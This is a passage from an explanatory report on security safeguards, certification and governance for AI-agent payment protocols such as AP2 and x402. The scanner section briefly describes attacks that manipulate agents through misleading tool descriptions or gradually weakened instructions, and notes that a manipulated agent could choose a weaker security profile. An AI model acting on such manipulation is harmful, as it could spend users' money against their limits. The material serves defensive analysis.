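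| Refuse a payment that someone has already used | No | No | In its slower mode |
| Tie the payment to the item | No | No | No |
| Wait for several confirmations | No, one at most | No | No, one at most |
| Tell caches not to store the paid page | No | No | No |

The servers also rejected malformed, insufficient and expired payments. Developers had mostly included the checks that need only the current message. The missing checks depend on earlier payments, the blockchain or other web software, and leaving them out causes no trouble until someone cheats or a connection fails. Even Coinbase's own kit had only two of the six safeguards, so inexperience with the protocol can't be the whole explanation.

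Three kits are a small sample, and kits in other languages may do better. The four servers were test services, so their operators may have been less careful than a shop would be.

Li and colleagues want the protocol and the kits to close these gaps by default. For caching, a kit would give every paid page the header that forbids caches from storing it. A shop owner who had never heard of web caches would then have the safeguard without doing anything.

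### A scanner for AP2

Developers can look for such gaps before launch. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that reads an AP2 system's source code, works out how its parts fit together, and selects the threats that apply from their catalogue of 48. It then checks the system in three ways:

- Fixed rules look for known faults in the code and settings.
- A language model compares how the agent, merchant, credential provider and payment processor each interpret the same transaction.
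- Another model attacks a temporary copy of the system.

The comparison between roles could be especially useful for catching mistakes like the confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's examples. Each company's software may be consistent by itself, and the fault appears only when two companies read the same number differently.

The researchers tested the scanner on 18 threats across four arrangements of their own testbed. It found 14: all six where buyer and seller shared a tool server, four of five where they had separate ones, three of five where each side used several agents, and one of two in a marketplace. The fixed rules alone found 10. The four threats the full scanner missed all involved manipulating a model, for example through a misleading tool description or a gradual weakening of its instructions. The scanner was better at finding ordinary software faults than openings for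 manipulation.

These results don't show how often the scanner raises false alarms, since a scanner that reported every threat every time would have found all 18. The scanner also needs source code, so a grocer can't use it on a wallet company's software. It can help developers who want to find faults in their own code, but other companies need a way to deal with developers who won't look for them.

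### Testing products before they connect

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. Card payments already work this way. Laboratories recognised by EMVCo test cards, card readers and 3-D Secure software against its specifications, and EMVCo publishes lists of approved products. EMVCo can't make a shop buy an approved reader, but the card networks can through their contracts.

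Certification can miss a security flaw if the test is too weak. During a chip payment, the terminal sends the card a number that should be unpredictable, so that a thief can't collect the card's answer in advance. Researchers at Cambridge reported in 2012 that some cash machines used predictable numbers, such as a counter. A counter could pass the approval test, which required only that four numbers in a row be different.

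Tests for agent payments should consist mostly of orders the software must refuse. A tester could send a credential provider the same payment twice, change the item after signing, or send three $60 orders at once when $70 of the budget remains. AP2 helps by requiring ordinary code for every validation step. A test result for that code stays valid until someone changes the code or its settings, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently the next day.

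### Contracts and fines

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers companies that store, process or transmit card details. The big card networks introduced it in 2004 to replace their separate security programmes. It has 12 broad requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and limiting which staff can see them. A council founded by the networks writes the standard, and each network enforces it through its contracts with merchants' banks.

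A merchant with more than six million Visa or Mastercard payments a year normally needs a full annual assessment, while most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Card networks fine the merchant's bank, which usually passes the cost on to the merchant. In 2007, for example, Visa fined Fifth Third Bank $880,000 after thieves stole millions of card numbers from its customer, the retailer TJX.

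Fines get attention but haven't produced steady compliance. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 27.9% of organisations still met every requirement at an interim check in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. The payment processor Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008, and criminals stole details of about 130 million cards from it that year. Visa argued that no company had ever been compliant at the time of a breach and removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, which was little help to anyone who had relied on the certification before the theft.

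PCI DSS may have done more good by giving merchants a reason not to hold card numbers. A shop that sends customers to its payment processor's page has far fewer requirements to meet. Similarly, a corner grocer that leaves AP2's mandate checks to a certified processor could be excused from most testing.

### Refusing to deal with careless companies

A company that controls access to many customers can enforce a safeguard by refusing access to those who neglect it, as the large email providers did with sender authentication. Browser makers have used this power more drastically. They decide which certificate authorities (the organisations that issue websites' certificates) their browsers trust.

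In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had kept the break-in quiet for weeks. Once it became public, the main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

After repeated failures in how Symantec checked certificate applicants, Chrome withdrew its trust in stages during 2018, by which time Symantec had sold the business. Symantec was too big for Chrome to drop all at once because, according to Google, it had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. The gradual withdrawal gave websites time to replace their certificates.

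Browser makers could act partly because they had evidence. Certificate Transparency, a system Google developed after the DigiNotar attack, puts certificates in public logs that nobody can edit without being detected. In 2015, Google discovered through these logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018.

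Card networks could publish which keys each agent platform uses and which versions of its software passed or failed the tests. Unlike a public log of purchases, this would not expose what households buy. The networks could also give a large platform a deadline to fix a fault, since an immediate ban would leave its users without groceries.

Refusal is risky because the company that refuses may compete with the one it punishes. Google started its own certificate authority in 2017, the same year it announced its action against Symantec. A payment network should publish its reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal, even when the evidence is as strong as it was against Symantec.

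### What the law can add

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. An x402 seller may have no contract with a card network, and no single company controls access to the seller's customers. A law can cover that seller and set minimum safeguards that companies can't negotiate away.

Laws depend on companies being ready to comply, though, as India's failed subscription payments showed. To avoid similar trouble, EU regulators delayed enforcing strong customer authentication on online card payments until the end of 2020, and British regulators delayed it until March 2022.

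A law can also require safe defaults without prescribing a message format. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require most software sold in the EU to have secure default settings. The act exempts free software that its developers don't supply commercially, so it might not cover a volunteer's x402 kit. A company that sells a shop system built on that kit would still be responsible for it.

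### Why verifiers should reject faulty messages

Early internet engineers often encouraged programmers to tolerate each other's mistakes. In a 1980 draft of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel advised programmers to be "conservative in what you do" and "liberal in what you accept from others". This advice, known as the robustness principle, helped imperfect programs work together in the internet's early years.

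In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023), Martin Thomson and David Schinazi reassessed the robustness principle, which advises receivers to tolerate senders' faults. They argue that when receivers tolerate a fault, the sender has no reason to fix it. More senders then copy the fault, and it in effect becomes part of the protocol, because new software that doesn't tolerate it can't connect.

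Suppose a wallet writes the $80 limit as "80.00" instead of 8000 cents. One grocer accepts the order by adding a rule that a decimal point means dollars. The wallet's developer sees orders succeed and never learns of the mistake, so other grocers have to add the same rule. Then another wallet sends "80" without a decimal point, and the grocers have to guess whether the user meant 80 dollars or 80 cents. If the first grocer had rejected the mandate with a clear error, the developer could have fixed it before launch.

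Thomson and Schinazi accept that tolerance can help in the short term, but they prefer companies to keep maintaining the protocol and its software. Strictness also doesn't have to prevent new features. Web certificates can mark an added field as critical. Software that doesn't understand a critical field must reject the certificate, but it can ignore unknown fields that aren't marked. AP2 already treats every limit in a mandate as critical, but a note about the coffee's packaging needn't be.

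### Who governs the agent protocols

Google and Mastercard have handed much of the work on mandates to the FIDO Alliance. The alliance's announcement named members from Mastercard and Visa as chairs of the payments group, which is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired a second group, on how agents sign in for users. According to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, only members can take part directly.

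x402 separates money from technical decisions. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the x402 Foundation in July with 40 members. A company has to join the Linux Foundation to become a member of the x402 fund, under Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, but Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* promises that anyone can contribute to the technical work.

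| Protocol or framework | Who governs it | Certification for agent payments |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance working groups | None announced, though FIDO certifies passkey products |
| EMVCo's draft framework | EMVCo, which six card networks own | None announced, though EMVCo approves other payment products |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | No independent scheme; OpenAI decides which shops may enter ChatGPT |
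| UCP | A project led by Google | Public tests, but no independent certificate |
| x402 | An open technical project, funded through the x402 Foundation | None announced |

EMVCo is the most likely to add certification for card payments, because it already has the testing laboratories. Its director of engagement, Oliver Manahan, listed changes to its approval processes among its work for 2026, though not specifically for agents. But EMVCo is still working from a draft, so the laboratories don't yet have settled requirements to test products against.

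Governments are working mainly on identity. By law, EU countries must offer their residents a certified digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD see these wallets as a basis for trust in shopping agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a general initiative on standards for AI agents. Neither effort certifies that shops refuse duplicate payments.

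### The case against early mandates

A compulsory safeguard can outlast the reasons for it. PCI DSS used to require staff to change their passwords every 90 days. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against routine changes because people respond by choosing weak, predictable variations, but PCI DSS didn't offer an alternative to the 90-day rule until 2022. Agent payments are changing faster than password practices. Within three months, Muse changed how most agents in Forter's data place orders.

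Certification also costs small companies more per sale. If an assessment costs $20,000, a platform with a million orders a year pays two cents an order, while a newcomer with 1,000 orders pays $20. Large companies can shape the requirements too. A payments group chaired by two card networks may write sensible rules, but it has little reason to make them easy to meet for bank transfers or x402.

Waiting to adopt common standards can also do harm. In the World Economic Forum article, FIDO's Andrew Shikiar points out that American card companies kept magnetic stripes for years after other countries had adopted chips, and switched only after heavy fraud losses. FIDO gains influence if companies adopt such standards early, but the history supports his argument.

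The risk of locking a bad design into a protocol depends on the safeguard. Engineers have known for decades how to refuse duplicate requests, so requiring that now is unlikely to prove a mistake. Methods for stopping an agent from favouring sponsored products are still changing too fast to require a particular one.

### Versions and security profiles

Publishing requirements in versions lets a standards body correct its mistakes, if old versions eventually expire. The PCI council published version 4.0 of its standard in March 2022, retired the previous version two years later, and gave companies until March 2025 to meet the most demanding new requirements. A future version of x402 could likewise require the payment identifier and set a date after which facilitators stop accepting payments without one.

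A security profile is a fixed selection of a protocol's options for a particular use. OAuth, which lets people give one app limited access to their account on another, leaves developers many choices, some of them risky for banking. The OpenID Foundation therefore wrote a stricter profile called FAPI. It also publishes free test software, and companies can certify themselves by submitting the results. Self-certification is cheaper than laboratory testing, and because the results are public, false claims are easier to challenge.

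AP2 could have a basic profile for orders that the user approves in person and a stricter one for unattended shopping. The stricter profile would require budget reservations, duplicate checks and quick revocation. A small grocer could start with the basic profile and still sell to the household whenever the user approves the basket. The user's mandate would have to name the lowest acceptable profile, or a manipulated agent could choose the basic one.

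Too many profiles would bring back the original problem. If every wallet and card network defined its own profile, a grocer would have to support a dozen slightly different sets of rules.

### When a purchase crosses two protocols

A safeguard can be lost between two systems even when each is well tested. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes AP2 as an extension for both A2A and UCP, and its samples include an unattended purchase paid through x402. An order may therefore begin under one protocol's rules and end under another's.

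Suppose the user signs an AP2 mandate with the $80 limit, but the shop accepts only ACP tokens. A gateway, a service that translates between protocols, could check the $74 order and request a token for that amount at that shop. The price limit would still apply, but the token can't carry the hash of the basket, so the user would lose AP2's protection against a swapped item.

Translating an AP2 mandate for another protocol also breaks the user's signature, which covers only the exact original text. Unless the gateway passes on the original too, the shop has to trust the gateway's claim that the user agreed.

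A gateway should refuse any order whose conditions it can't pass on or enforce itself, unless the user agrees to drop them. For instance, it could track spending against the $300 monthly limit and make x402 payments only while money remains. It couldn't promise a chargeback on a stablecoin payment, so it should ask the user before switching from a card. Testing products separately won't show whether a gateway does this, so certification has to include complete purchases that cross from one protocol to another.

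Companies are trying to reduce the need for translation between protocols. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies want to simplify agent payments for platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes a signed record meant to work across different agents, wallets and payment networks. If the same record travels with the order, each company can check the user's original limits. But every new protocol adds another point where those limits can be lost, and PYMNTS lists eight companies developing the Personal Agent Protocol alone.
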